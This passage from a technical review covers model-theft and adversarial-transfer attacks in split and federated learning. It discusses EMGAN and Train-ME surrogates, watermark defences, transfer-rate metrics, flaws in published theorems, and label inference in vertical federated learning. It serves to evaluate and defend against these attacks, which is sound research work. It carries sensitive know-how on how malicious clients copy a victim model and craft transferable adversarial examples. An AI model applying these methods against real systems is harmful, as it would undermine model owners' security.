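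With 50 images, the surrogate's accuracy rises by about 4 points between five and ten clients, then stays level. Without images, it falls at ten clients, then rises at 20 and 50. The number of epochs also increases with the number of clients, so the first four rows alone don't show which one changes the accuracy. The last row helps because it appears to be a ten-client test that Li and colleagues ran for only 200 epochs. When the length of training stays the same, going from five clients to ten lowers the surrogate's accuracy by 5.4 points with images and 4.3 without.

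The two ten-client rows are the most informative to compare. The attacker takes part in about 200 epochs in both, but the victim trains for twice as long in one. The surrogate does better in the longer run, by 9.7 points with images and 2.5 without. The text gives the difference as 3 per cent, which fits only the second figure. Li and colleagues think the attack benefits because the server changes more between the attacker's appearances, which would fit their finding that inconsistent gradients lead to better surrogates. They say they compared these runs with Train-ME, but the table doesn't include those results, so some of the improvement could come from better client-side layers.

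### Does a changing model protect itself?

Changes to the model during training protect it from a client that has no useful images and builds its surrogate only after training. GAN-ME scored between 40 and 46 per cent in both papers, although the papers used different variants of split federated training. The protection largely disappears if the client is present from the first epoch, and it does not apply to a client with enough real images.

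The evidence against self-protection is strong for one case but limited otherwise. The attack results in EMGAN's main text appear to cover only VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, although the set-up lists three other datasets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack weakens when the data has more classes or the server holds more layers. In their tests with six, seven and eight server layers, accuracy and fidelity fell.

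Li and colleagues name adversarial attacks as one of the attacker's two goals, but the closest test in the main text is fidelity, or label agreement with the victim. They otherwise measure only accuracy. The public code, *SFL MEA*, has separate scripts for fine-tuning and training from scratch, and its description lists tests of model extraction and of reconstructing private inputs, but none of adversarial examples. The 81.25 per cent accuracy reached without any real images is therefore evidence that the stolen model is useful, but not yet that attacks built on it would fool the victim.

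### Theft in split training after EMGAN

In some newer work on theft in split learning, the server is the thief and the client is the victim. *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which the server copies a client's layers, and *Model Rake* (2025) proposes a defence against that kind of theft. These results carry over poorly to a malicious client. The client sends the outputs of its layers to the server at every step, so the server can train its copy on them, but the client never receives the outputs of the server's layers.

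Two papers from 2025 instead try to prove ownership after a theft by using watermarks, hidden patterns that only the owner knows how to find. In *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious client that redistributes the client-side layers. Their server adds a small extra gradient to each gradient it returns, which trains the client's layers to produce activations with a secret pattern. Even when the extra gradient was at most 1 per cent as large as the ordinary one, checks recovered at least 99 per cent of the pattern, and accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the unmarked model's.

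An EMGAN surrogate should carry this watermark, because it contains the client's layers unchanged. However, to check for it, the owner needs the suspect model's internal activations, which a thief who offers only predictions would not provide. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the extra gradient also makes extraction harder. It probably does not, since EMGAN works despite much larger changes in the gradients from one epoch to the next.

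Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*, place the owner's mark in the parameters of the server's layers. They report that it survives common attempts at removal, such as fine-tuning the model, pruning its weights or storing them at lower precision. These attempts all start with the marked parameters, which a malicious client never has. The client trains replacements from random values, so its surrogate probably would not contain the mark.

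## Measuring whether the surrogate's adversarial examples fool the real model

Accuracy and fidelity measure how well a surrogate copies the victim model on ordinary images. A separate test is needed to see whether the surrogate's adversarial examples also fool the victim. The main direct evidence for split federated learning is a small experiment in the appendix of Li et al. (2023).

### Running the test

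A model's owner can run the test in full, because the owner has the victim and can train a surrogate as the attacker would.

1. Fix the attack: targeted or untargeted, the limit ε and the pixel scale it refers to, the step size and the number of steps.
2. Take test images that neither model trained on, and record the label each model gives them.
3. Build one adversarial example from each image, using only the surrogate's gradients.
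4. Run each example through the victim once and record the new label.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, set strict rules for testing transfer. The attacker may use only one surrogate and may not use the victim's parameters, gradients or answers. A malicious client breaks the rule on parameters because its surrogate contains the victim's first layers, but the test can still follow the other rules. If the attacker uses the victim's answers to improve its adversarial examples, the test measures a query attack instead of transfer.

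### Transfer rate and transfer accuracy

In their study of federated learning, Li, Gao and Wang define two measures from four sets of images. Write x′ for the adversarial version of image x, y for its true label, and S and V for the labels given by the surrogate and the victim:

s₁ = {x : S(x) = y}, the images the surrogate first gets right

s₂ = {x : S(x′) ≠ y}, the images whose altered version fools the surrogate

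s₃ = {x : V(x) = y}, the images the victim first gets right

s₄ = {x : V(x′) ≠ y}, the images whose altered version the victim gets wrong

Then

transfer rate = |s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ s₃ ∩ s₄| / |s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ s₃|

transfer accuracy = 1 − |s₄| / (number of images)

The transfer rate is the share of altered images fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim, counting only images that both models classified correctly before they were altered. Transfer accuracy is the victim's accuracy on all the altered images, so a lower value is better for the attacker.

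Here is an invented example with 1,000 test images:

| Images | Number | Victim wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right at first, surrogate fooled | 850 | 680 |
| Victim right at first, surrogate wrong at first or not fooled | 70 | 20 |
| Victim wrong at first | 80 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 |

The transfer rate is 680 / 850, or 80 per cent. The transfer accuracy is 1 − 780 / 1,000, or 22 per cent. The victim would have made 80 of those 780 errors without any attack.

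Papers also report an "attack success rate", but they calculate it in different ways. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, calculates it over all the adversarial examples, which gives 78 per cent here. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the victim first classified correctly, to exclude existing errors. That gives 700 / 920, or 76 per cent. Dividing the 680 transferred examples by all 1,000 images gives 68 per cent. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which defines the transfer rate as Li, Gao and Wang do, warns against this last method because the result also depends on both models' accuracy and on how well the attack works against the surrogate.

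The transfer rate is the better measure of the surrogate, but it can make a weak attack look dangerous. If only 50 examples fool the surrogate and 45 of them also fool the victim, the rate is 90 per cent, even though the attack succeeded on few images. Transfer accuracy would show this weakness, so it makes sense to report both.

Two surrogates' transfer rates may cover different images, because each rate leaves out the images its surrogate got wrong before any attack, and a poor surrogate gets more wrong. Wang and colleagues avoid this by testing on images that every model in the comparison gets right before the attack. Sample size also limits the comparison. With 850 images, a rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, not counting differences between training runs.

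For a targeted attack, the test should leave out images whose true label is already the target label, because the victim would usually give them that label anyway. If the tester picks the target at random from ten classes and keeps these images, about a tenth of the images count as successes even if the attack has no effect.

### The 2023 experiment

Li and colleagues built their surrogates with Train-ME and 1,000 real training images. For every N from 2 to 8, they attacked the victim with untargeted FGSM at a strength of 0.1 and with targeted PGD at 0.002 for 50 iterations.

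FGSM's success fell from 82.7 per cent at N = 2 to 37.7 per cent at N = 8. Targeted PGD stayed near 100 per cent up to N = 6, then dropped to 73.4 per cent at N = 7 and 34.2 per cent at N = 8. In the running example, a client with 1,000 images could therefore get almost any label it chose from the victim model.

Surprisingly, the targeted attack did better than FGSM despite having the harder goal, but it took fifty steps and FGSM took one. The experiment changes the goal and the method together, so it can't show how much either matters.

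### Comparing transfer with fidelity

The next table shows these results alongside the fidelity of Train-ME surrogates at the three cuts in the main fine-tuning comparison. All figures are percentages.

| N | Fidelity | FGSM success | Targeted PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.29 | 82.7 | near 100 |
| 5 | 94.84 | in between | near 100 |
| 8 | 71.79 | 37.7 | 34.2 |

Fidelity and transfer both fall as the server keeps more layers. Three data points can't show much more than that, because even if fidelity and FGSM success were unrelated, the points would have the same order on both measures one time in six.

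PGD's success rate does not fall in proportion to fidelity. Between N = 2 and N = 5, fidelity falls by more than 4 points and PGD's success rate hardly changes. Between N = 5 and N = 8, fidelity falls by 23 points and the success rate by about 65. If there is a level of fidelity below which targeted attacks start to fail, it lies between 94.84 and 71.79 per cent, which is too wide a range to use as a security threshold. Li and colleagues also report a fidelity of 96.94 per cent at N = 4, for a separately trained victim, but this is in the range where PGD already succeeded almost every time.

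When N rises, the surrogate becomes less faithful and also shares fewer layers with the victim, nine at N = 2 and three at N = 8. Either change could weaken the attack, so testing more values of N would not settle whether fidelity causes the transfer. A better experiment would hold N at 5, which keeps the shared layers at six, and vary the number of training images to change the fidelity.

### Which attacker the result describes

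The transfer result comes from Train-ME, which makes no gradient queries, so it does not show whether gradients help an attacker. It also does not cover clients without training images. At N = 5, the surrogates that Craft-ME and GAN-ME built from noise had a fidelity of 86 to 87 per cent, which is in the range where transfer might fail. GM-ME's fidelity was even lower, but its attacks might transfer better than its fidelity suggests because it matches gradients.

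The experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the client-side layers either. Li and colleagues give no transfer result for the naive baseline, which lacks them. Of the missing results, this would be the most useful, because it would show what an attacker gains by being a client.

Indirect evidence suggests that the gain is large. Wang and colleagues ran targeted PGD from an ordinary ResNet-50 against three separately trained ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The average success rate was 0.0 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the split surrogates up to N = 6. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet has many more classes than CIFAR-10 and the three classifiers had different architectures from the surrogate.

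However, shared layers do not guarantee transfer. Wang and colleagues also tested surrogates with the same last stages as the victim but different first stages, and attacks transferred weakly when the first stages behaved differently. The malicious client's surrogate instead shares the victim's first layers and has different last ones. At N = 8, the shared layers were evidently not enough for reliable targeted attacks.

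### How large was the perturbation?

Li and colleagues do not state the pixel scale for the FGSM strength of 0.1. On pixels that run from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.1 is about 26/255. On pixels from −1 to 1, the range to which *EMGAN* clips its mixed images, it is about 13/255. If Li and colleagues divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, as is common for CIFAR-10, it would be roughly 6/255.

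Doubling the perturbation limit can greatly change an attack's success rate. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, ran white-box PGD against a small network for handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.68 per cent at a limit of 0.01, 78.64 per cent at 0.05 and 1.22 per cent at 0.10. CIFAR-10 photographs and transferred attacks would give a different curve, but a success rate means little if the reader doesn't know the perturbation limit.

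The PGD setting is ambiguous in another way. If 0.002 is the step size, fifty steps can move a pixel by at most 0.1, the same as FGSM. If it is the total limit, a pixel on a 0-to-1 scale can change by only about half a brightness level in an ordinary image file, and rounding could erase the change. It seems more likely to be the step size.

It is also unclear which images the success rates cover. The victim in the main fine-tuning tests misclassified 8.11 per cent of images before any attack. If the FGSM rates count all images, and the attack corrected none of those errors, then the success rate on images the victim originally classified correctly was about 81 per cent at N = 2 and 32 per cent at N = 8. The correction is proportionally larger for weaker attacks. The 2023 code is in the "old-commit" branch of *SFL MEA*, where a reader could try to check both the scale and the denominator.

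### Controls for a sound test

Five additions would make a result of this kind much easier to interpret.

- **An independent surrogate.** Train a surrogate on the attacker's images without the client-side layers, and use it to attack the same victim with the same settings. The difference in success is what the client's layers contribute. The independent surrogate may do quite well by itself: in Li, Gao and Wang's tests, one trained separately on CIFAR-10 reached a transfer rate of 71.94 per cent against a federated model.

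- **A white-box upper bound.** Run the same attack with the victim's own gradients. Wang and colleagues divide the transfer success by this white-box success. In one of their tests, PGD transferred between two robust classifiers only 13.6 per cent of the time, but the white-box attack itself managed only 42.0 per cent, so the surrogate was about a third as good as the real model. The 82.7 per cent for FGSM at N = 2 needs the same treatment. If white-box FGSM reached 85 per cent, the surrogate was almost perfect, and if it reached 100 per cent, there was a real gap.

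- **Random noise of equal size.** Move every pixel up or down by ε at random and count the victim's errors. If noise already fooled the victim on 20 per cent of images, more than half of FGSM's 37.7 per cent at N = 8 could be ordinary damage to the picture. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about the common limit of 16/255. When they reduced it to 4/255, the average transfer success of the strongest attack they tested from an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 71.9 to 14.3 per cent, although it still fooled its own surrogate 96.4 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that large limits overstate transfer. But a smaller limit weakens genuine transfer as well, so the drop alone can't separate the two explanations. Noise at the same limit can.

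- **Several perturbation limits.** PGD's near-perfect score from N = 2 to N = 6 may hide real differences between those surrogates, because a strong enough attack succeeds from all of them. Repeating the test at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would show where each one begins to fail. Wang and colleagues use 4/255 as their main setting, which is below every plausible reading of the 2023 FGSM limit.

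- **A victim trained for robustness.** The 2023 rates may not carry over to a model trained on adversarial examples. At 4/255, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4 per cent of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests, while white-box PGD managed 32.2 per cent.

The last control is easy to get wrong because an attacker can also train its surrogate for robustness. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attackers who must use an ordinary surrogate with attackers who may choose a defended one. On CIFAR-10, having that choice increased the expected accuracy loss by 12.58 points, to several times its previous level. A malicious client would have a further advantage if the owner trained the whole split model for robustness, because the client would receive the robust client-side layers as part of the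 protocol. Testing such a model only with ordinary surrogates would probably make it look safer than it is.

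## Federated clients that have data or a local model but not the model under attack

A client in split training starts with part of the victim model. A client in ordinary federated learning starts with the whole model, so it can run PGD on it directly and needs no surrogate. In two variants of federated learning, the attacker lacks the victim model. In the first, the training software hides the global model from the client, so an attacker has only its own data. In the second, each client adapts the global model to its own data, so an attacker can read its own version but not another client's.

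Li, Gao and Wang (2023, revised November 2024), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, studied the case where the global model is hidden from the malicious client. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, studied attacks between clients with personalised models.

### How the specification changes

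| Item | Split training, L = 11 and N = 5 | Hidden global model | Personalised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters the attacker can read | The victim's first six layers | None | Its own version of the whole network |
| Gradient queries to the victim | Yes, during training | None | None |
| Prediction queries to the victim | None | None in the main tests | None |
| Data | 1,000 training images | 500 training images per malicious client | Its own training images |
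| Model under attack | The whole split model | The final global model | Another client's version |

Li, Gao and Wang give Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, as an example of a hidden model. It learns to predict the next word through an app, and they argue that an attacker could get the global model only by breaking into the app or decrypting its traffic. But ordinary software has to decrypt the model to run it, so calling the model hidden only assumes that an attacker won't make the effort to extract it.

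In one attack, malicious clients train honestly and send honest updates, so a server that screens updates for tampering will not detect the attackers. After training, the clients pool their images, train a surrogate model on them, and use it to build adversarial examples.

### How many clients' data the attacker needs

Li, Gao and Wang divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images evenly and at random among 100 clients. The victim model was either ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, or a small convolutional network (CNN) from McMahan and colleagues' original work on federated learning. They attacked it with ten steps of untargeted PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They stopped training at 90 per cent accuracy for ResNet50 and 75 per cent for the CNN to keep differences in accuracy from distorting the comparison.

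With ResNet50 and a surrogate trained on one machine, the transfer rate depended on the attacker's share of the clients as follows.

| Share of clients | Training images | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 2.49 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 57.69 |
| 30% | 15,000 | 83.91 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 68.94 |

A single client rarely succeeds with this basic method. Surprisingly, an attacker with all the data does worse than one with 30 per cent. Li, Gao and Wang suggest that a surrogate trained on few images is too inaccurate to resemble the victim, and that once it is accurate enough, the difference between central and federated training matters most. This explains why the success rate stops rising, but less clearly why it falls by 15 points.

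Better training helps most when data is scarce. Starting the surrogate from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and varying the images with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of alterations, raised the transfer rate from about 3 to 36 per cent with one client's data. The rate reached 48 per cent with two clients' data and passed 80 per cent with seven to ten. Any participant can download a pre-trained network, so a threat model should assume the attacker has one.

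Stronger attacks also helped. AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods, passed 80 per cent with data from three clients, while an attack that exploits the shortcut connections in ResNets needed data from ten.

### Checking the headline figures

The most quotable result, a transfer rate of over 80 per cent with 3 per cent of the clients, comes from AutoAttack. PGD on an ordinary surrogate reached only 57.69 per cent, even with more than three times as much data.

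Several other statements are hard to reconcile:

- The 2023 introduction gives AutoAttack 81 per cent with 5 per cent of clients and 85 per cent with 7. The revised text gives over 80 per cent with 3 per cent of clients and a maximum of 85 per cent with 10. Both can be right only if the curve is almost flat from three clients to ten.
- The text gives ordinary PGD a transfer rate of 90 per cent with 20 per cent of clients, but a table gives 83.91 per cent with 30.
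- The text claims more than 40 per cent with "one or more clients", but its own figure for one client is 36.
- The transfer rate for a central surrogate with all the data is 71.94 per cent in one table and 68.94 in another.

The broad result that an attacker with a few thousand real training images is dangerous still holds. But given these caveats, an owner shouldn't use the paper to set a precise limit on how many clients may collude.

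The number of colluding clients is a poor measure of the threat. Transfer rates were over 60 per cent for one client in ten, over 70 per cent for three in thirty and 57.69 per cent for ten in a hundred, and the colluding clients held 5,000 images in total in each case. A single hospital in a group of ten may therefore be about as dangerous as ten colluding phone owners in a group of a hundred.

### Predictions and similar images

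Li, Gao and Wang also let an attacker query the victim for predictions, with 500 queries for each client's worth of data. This attacker did slightly better than the basic one, which made no queries. An attacker that made no queries but trained its surrogate in a federated way beat both. Predictions seem to add little for a client that already has real images with true labels, much as gradients added little in the split experiments.

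An outsider depends on the target model's predictions. Ahamed and colleagues tested such an attacker and found that federated training did not make copying harder. After 5,000 queries, a surrogate trained from scratch had a fidelity of 52.74 per cent against a ResNet trained by five clients and 51.74 per cent against a centrally trained one. They did not test adversarial examples.

Li, Gao and Wang trained one surrogate on a participant's images and another on images from the same distribution that the victim had not learned from. Attacks from the second surrogate transferred less well. A surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 was ineffective. They conclude that the participant's training data is crucial.

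The CIFAR-100 test is weak support for this. CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10, and the transfer rate counts only images that the surrogate first classifies correctly, so it isn't clear how to score a surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 images. The test provides little evidence about an attacker who collects new pictures of the right classes. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between models trained on separate sets of images from one source.

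### A federated surrogate transfers almost perfectly

When the attacker has the whole training set, transfer rates depend heavily on how it trains the surrogate. The rates are given in per cent.

| Surrogate | Federated ResNet50 | Central ResNet50 | Federated CNN | Central CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | 99.83 | 97.67 | 76.32 | 71.84 |
| Central | 71.94 | 91.48 | 56.59 | 68.19 |

Li, Gao and Wang say that attacks transfer better between models trained in the same way. The results for federated victims fit this claim, but the results for central victims don't, because attacks built on federated surrogates succeeded against them more often than attacks built on central surrogates. Federated training seems to produce a better surrogate for both kinds of victim. Averaging may make the model smoother, which Demontis and colleagues found to help transfer, but this experiment did not measure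 smoothness.

The 99.83 per cent result does not apply to an attacker with limited data. Attackers can imitate federated training by dividing their own images among simulated clients, but this raised the transfer rate only slightly when they had just a few clients' images. The rate approached 99 per cent as the attacker's data approached the full training set. The attacker does not need to know how the data was divided among the real clients, since using a different random division made no significant difference over four repeats.

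Anyone repeating the test should start the surrogate and victim from different random parameters. If both start from the same parameters, they could end up more alike than an attacker could make them when the software hides the starting model.

Li, Gao and Wang also tested what happens if a copy of the victim model leaks during training. They saved the victim at epochs 20, 40 and 60 of about 75 and used each saved copy as the surrogate. The transfer rates were 89.98, 91.45 and 94.66 per cent, respectively. Even the epoch-20 copy gave the attacker a higher transfer rate than a surrogate trained centrally on the entire training set.

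The same table gives a rate of 91.48 per cent for a white-box attack. Under the paper's definition it should be 100 per cent, because the surrogate and victim are the same model and every example that fools one fools the other. The figure is identical to the rate between two central ResNet50 models, so it may be a mislabelled copy of that result.

### Uneven data and averaging reduce transfer from a central surrogate

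Li, Gao and Wang then varied how the victim was trained and attacked it with centrally trained surrogates. The next table gives Spearman correlations with the transfer rate. A value of 1 means the two always rise together, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

| What they increased | ResNet50 | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Maximum classes per client, with 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
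| Evenness of the class mix across clients | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Variation in how much data each client has | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| Clients averaged per round, surrogate with all the data | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| Clients averaged per round, surrogate with 30 clients' data | −0.71 | −0.77 |

Attacks transferred less when the data was split among more clients, when each client had fewer classes, and when the server averaged more clients per round. For the CNN, the evenness of the class mix and of the amount of data had no detectable effect on transfer. These correlations measure how consistent each pattern is, not how large its effect on transfer is.

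Uneven data probably has this effect because a client with mostly cats and ships trains its copy to separate cats from ships. The average of many such copies differs from a model trained on all the images together, so a central surrogate's gradients are less useful for attacking the averaged model. Averaging over more clients also cancels more of the quirks that each copy learned from its own images, which leaves fewer for an attack to exploit.

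Both explanations concern a mismatch between the victim and a *central* surrogate. Li, Gao and Wang advise defenders to average more clients per round, and the trend held with three other ways of combining updates, but they tested this advice only against central surrogates. They also note that attackers benefit from training the surrogate in a federated way, which could remove much of the protection.

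White-box PGD tests the victim's own robustness separately. When the federated and central CNNs had equal accuracy before the attack, it reduced their accuracy to 3.68 and 1.24 per cent respectively. For ordinary ResNet50 models, federated accuracy fell to 0.05 per cent and central accuracy to 0.01 per cent, a difference of four images in 10,000.

### What the bound assumes

Li, Gao and Wang support these results with a theorem about R, the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's input gradients. It gives a lower bound on the expected R, which has the form

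R ≥ c₁(T + c₂)‖θ*‖² / (B + C + c₃)

T is the total number of training steps, θ* denotes the parameters of the best centrally trained model, and the c's stand for terms that don't matter here. B grows with the unevenness of the data and with E, the number of local steps between averages. C is 4E²G²/K, where G bounds the size of the gradients and K is the number of clients taking part in each round.

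More uneven data makes B larger and the lower bound on transfer smaller. This reduces the amount of transfer that is guaranteed, but the actual amount could stay the same or rise, so the paper's conclusion that attacks transfer less doesn't follow.

The same reasoning would also contradict the experiments on averaging. A larger K makes C smaller and the bound larger, which would suggest that averaging over more clients increases transfer.

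The proof's assumptions are a bigger problem, and because of them it does not support the experimental results. It requires the gradient with respect to the input to point along the model's parameters, which is true of logistic regression but not of ResNet50. It then uses a sum of squares, Σ(xθ)², as the loss. That sum is smallest at θ = 0, so θ* is zero. The bound then guarantees only that R is at least zero, and the cosine with a zero vector is undefined. If θ* were not zero, the bound would grow without limit as T increased, although a cosine cannot exceed 1.

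The theorem on averaging is sound, but it applies to averaging the outputs of independently trained models, whereas federated learning averages the parameters of models that share a starting point. The theorem splits a model's expected squared error on adversarial inputs into a fixed part and a variance part. Averaging n models divides the variance part by n, so averaging ten would remove 90 per cent of it.

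### Attacking another client's personalised model

Kim, Madaan and colleagues had already measured attacks between clients in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022). They split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and trained MobileNetV2 in three ways. The next table gives average accuracies in per cent. An internal attacker is another client, and an external attacker trains a separate federated model.

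| Training | No attack | Internal attacker | External attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared global model | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| Personalised models | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| Each client trains alone | 38 | 33 | 38 |

Kim and colleagues classify an internal attacker's knowledge as white-box for a shared model, grey-box for personalised models and black-box for clients that train alone. Clients that trained alone were the hardest to attack, but their models were wrong most of the time even without an attack. Personalised models were much more accurate and kept a little of the protection.

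Xiong and colleagues study personalised models under FedProx, a version of federated learning that penalises each client for moving its parameters far from the global model. They say the attacker has black-box knowledge in their threat model but grey-box knowledge in their experiments. Grey-box is more accurate, because a current client receives the same global model as its victim at the start of a round and so knows exactly where the victim's local training began. A client in split learning has no comparable knowledge of the server's layers.

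### Measuring transfer by the gap in loss

Xiong and colleagues define transferability as the difference between the attacker's and victim's loss on the same adversarial example x′:

gap = |ℒ_A(x′) − ℒ_V(x′)|

A small gap means strong transfer, provided the example works on the attacker's model. This definition is convenient for a proof, but it does not always match the attacker's goal of making the victim's model misclassify the example. Suppose the attacker's model gives the true class a probability of 0.05 and the victim's gives it 0.60. The gap is about 2.5, and the attack fails because the victim's model still prefers the true class. If the probabilities are instead 0.001 and 0.05 and there are ten classes, the gap is larger, about 3.9, but the attack succeeds because some other class must have a probability above 0.05.

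The proof turns differences in labels into differences in parameters, and those into differences in loss.

1. Assume that the loss changes by at most ι times the distance between two sets of parameters. The gap is then at most ι‖w_A − w_V‖, where w_A and w_V are the attacker's and victim's parameters.
2. Both clients start the round from the same global model, so this distance is zero at first.
3. Each local training step multiplies the existing distance by at most b, then adds at most ηDG. Here η is the learning rate, G is the largest gradient at that step, and D measures how much the two clients' labels differ.
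4. Adding up m local steps gives

gap ≤ ιηD(G₁ + bG₂ + … + bᵐ⁻¹Gₘ)

The steps are numbered in reverse, so G₁ belongs to the last one. The factor b is 1 − ημ + ηγ, where μ is the strength of the FedProx penalty and γ limits how fast the gradients can change. A stronger penalty keeps the clients' models closer together, which also makes it easier to use one client's model to attack another's.

The theorem as printed has a plus sign between the label difference and the sum, but the proof gives a product. The printed label difference is also always zero, because it adds up signed differences over all classes and each client's label shares sum to one. The experiments use absolute differences instead, D = Σ|p_V(c) − p_A(c)|, where p_V(c) and p_A(c) are the shares of class c in the victim's and attacker's data. If the attacker has half cats and half dogs and the victim has half cats and half ships,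 D is 1. If they have no classes in common, D is 2.

Even after these corrections, the bound covers only differences in labels. Two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses but different scanners would have a D of zero, so the bound would imply that their models were identical. In practice, different images give different gradients, even within a class.

If its assumptions hold, an upper bound on the gap guarantees similar losses, and therefore transfer, when D is small. The losses may still be similar when D is large, so the bound does not guarantee that a client with unusual data is protected.

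### Was this the first theoretical analysis?

The 2023 paper by Li, Gao and Wang included a theoretical analysis of the transfer of adversarial examples in federated learning, and they published the revised version with its theorems in November 2024. Xiong and colleagues do not cite it. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first work to analyse this transfer theoretically, which is wrong as worded. The earlier theorem has serious faults, but it was an attempt to answer the same question.

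A narrower claim is more plausible. Li, Gao and Wang's theorem compares a central model with a federated one, while the newer bound compares two personalised clients using their label distributions. Kim and colleagues had called the theoretical link between model differences and transfer an open question and reported only measurements.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Xiong and colleagues trained VGG-11 and the larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 10 or 100 clients. They ran four iterative variants of FGSM for 100 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Attack success fell sharply as the distance between the two clients' parameters grew. The loss gap grew with the label difference D, but the Spearman correlations were moderate, over 0.4 on one dataset and over 0.5 on the other, which leaves much of the variation between pairs of clients unexplained.

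Uneven data also gave undefended clients no useful protection. The paper says that attacks tended to be slightly less effective with uneven data, but in its tables accuracy under attack is below 1 per cent whether the data was even or uneven, on both datasets and both networks.

The proposed defence combines adversarial training with a module that filters each image before it reaches the network. The module uses singular value decomposition, which expresses an image as a sum of simple patterns of different strengths. During training it learns a mask that weakens the patterns attackers exploit. The next table compares this defence with an existing method of federated adversarial training, using VGG-11 for both. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then the lowest percentage accuracy under any of the four attacks.

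| Data | Adversarial training | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 93.53 / 78.01 | 92.62 / 79.87 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 86.14 / 45.14 | 83.56 / 49.89 |
| SVHN, even | 95.69 / 42.93 | 95.67 / 45.55 |
| SVHN, uneven | 93.56 / 27.38 | 94.05 / 28.48 |

Adversarial training provides most of the protection. The full defence improves the worst case by 1.1 to 4.8 points here, and by up to 8.4 points with WideResNet. Defended models are much less accurate under attack when the data is uneven, although the theorem implies that uneven data should hinder the attacker. With uneven data, the defended VGG-11 loses 30 points on CIFAR-10 under attack but only 9 on clean images, probably because adversarial training works less well when each client sees few classes.

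Xiong and colleagues do not compare their defence with Kim and colleagues' earlier defence against attacks between clients, which combines adversarial training with personalised models. Their tables also do not show whether the attackers' local models included the defence, as a malicious client's model normally would.

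## Adjusting the threat model for vertical, U-shaped and device-cloud splits

In the split federated training described so far, every client holds whole images, supplies the labels, runs only the first layers and takes part in training. Other arrangements change one or more of these conditions. In vertical federated learning, a client has only some of the features and usually no labels. In a U-shaped split, the client also holds the last layers. In device-cloud inference, the attacker may arrive after training ends.

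### Vertical federated learning

A bank and an online shop know different things about the same customers, and vertical federated learning trains one model on both sets of features. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, describe the usual roles. Passive parties hold only features, while an active party holds the labels and sometimes features too. After matching their records, the passive parties run their own first layers and send the activations to the active party. It combines them, runs the top part of the network, and returns a gradient for each activation. With K parties, the model computes

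V(x) = f(C₁(x₁), C₂(x₂), …, C_K(x_K))

Here xₖ stands for the features that party k holds, Cₖ for its layers and f for the top part. For a malicious passive party, the specification changes as follows:

- The attacker knows only its own layers. The parties do not average their layers, and each may use a different architecture.
- It has its share of the features for every training case, whereas the baseline client had 1,000 complete images.
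- It has no labels and cannot choose the label for a case. This rules out attacks that send noise with invented labels, or one activation with all ten labels.
- It receives one gradient per case, and sometimes less. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) considers a protocol that encrypts the results for individual cases, so the party sees only gradients averaged over a batch.
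- It takes part in predictions after deployment, because the model needs its activation.

### Completing the model from one party's layers

*Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a passive party can learn to predict the private labels. After training honestly, the party uses a few labelled cases to add new top layers to its own, much as in Train-ME. Unlike Train-ME, the attack also learns from the party's many unlabelled cases, and the new layers must work from one party's features alone.

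Fu and colleagues cut every CIFAR-10 image in half and gave one half to each of two parties. The parties ran ResNet-18 networks, and the server ran four fully connected layers. The complete model reached 82.80 per cent accuracy. The next table gives the attacker's accuracy, in per cent, on training and test images.

| Labelled images | With its trained layers | With randomly initialised layers |
|---|---|---|
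| 10 | 65.54 / 52.35 | 11.57 / 11.38 |
| 40 | 80.24 / 62.99 | 16.98 / 16.83 |
| 320 | 85.44 / 63.92 | 32.86 / 32.18 |

The attacker's own layers account for most of the difference, as they did for Train-ME. They also perform much better on training images than on new ones, probably because the server's gradients carried information about the training labels. The first number in each cell is therefore the relevant one for stealing training labels, and the second is relevant for building a surrogate that works on new inputs.

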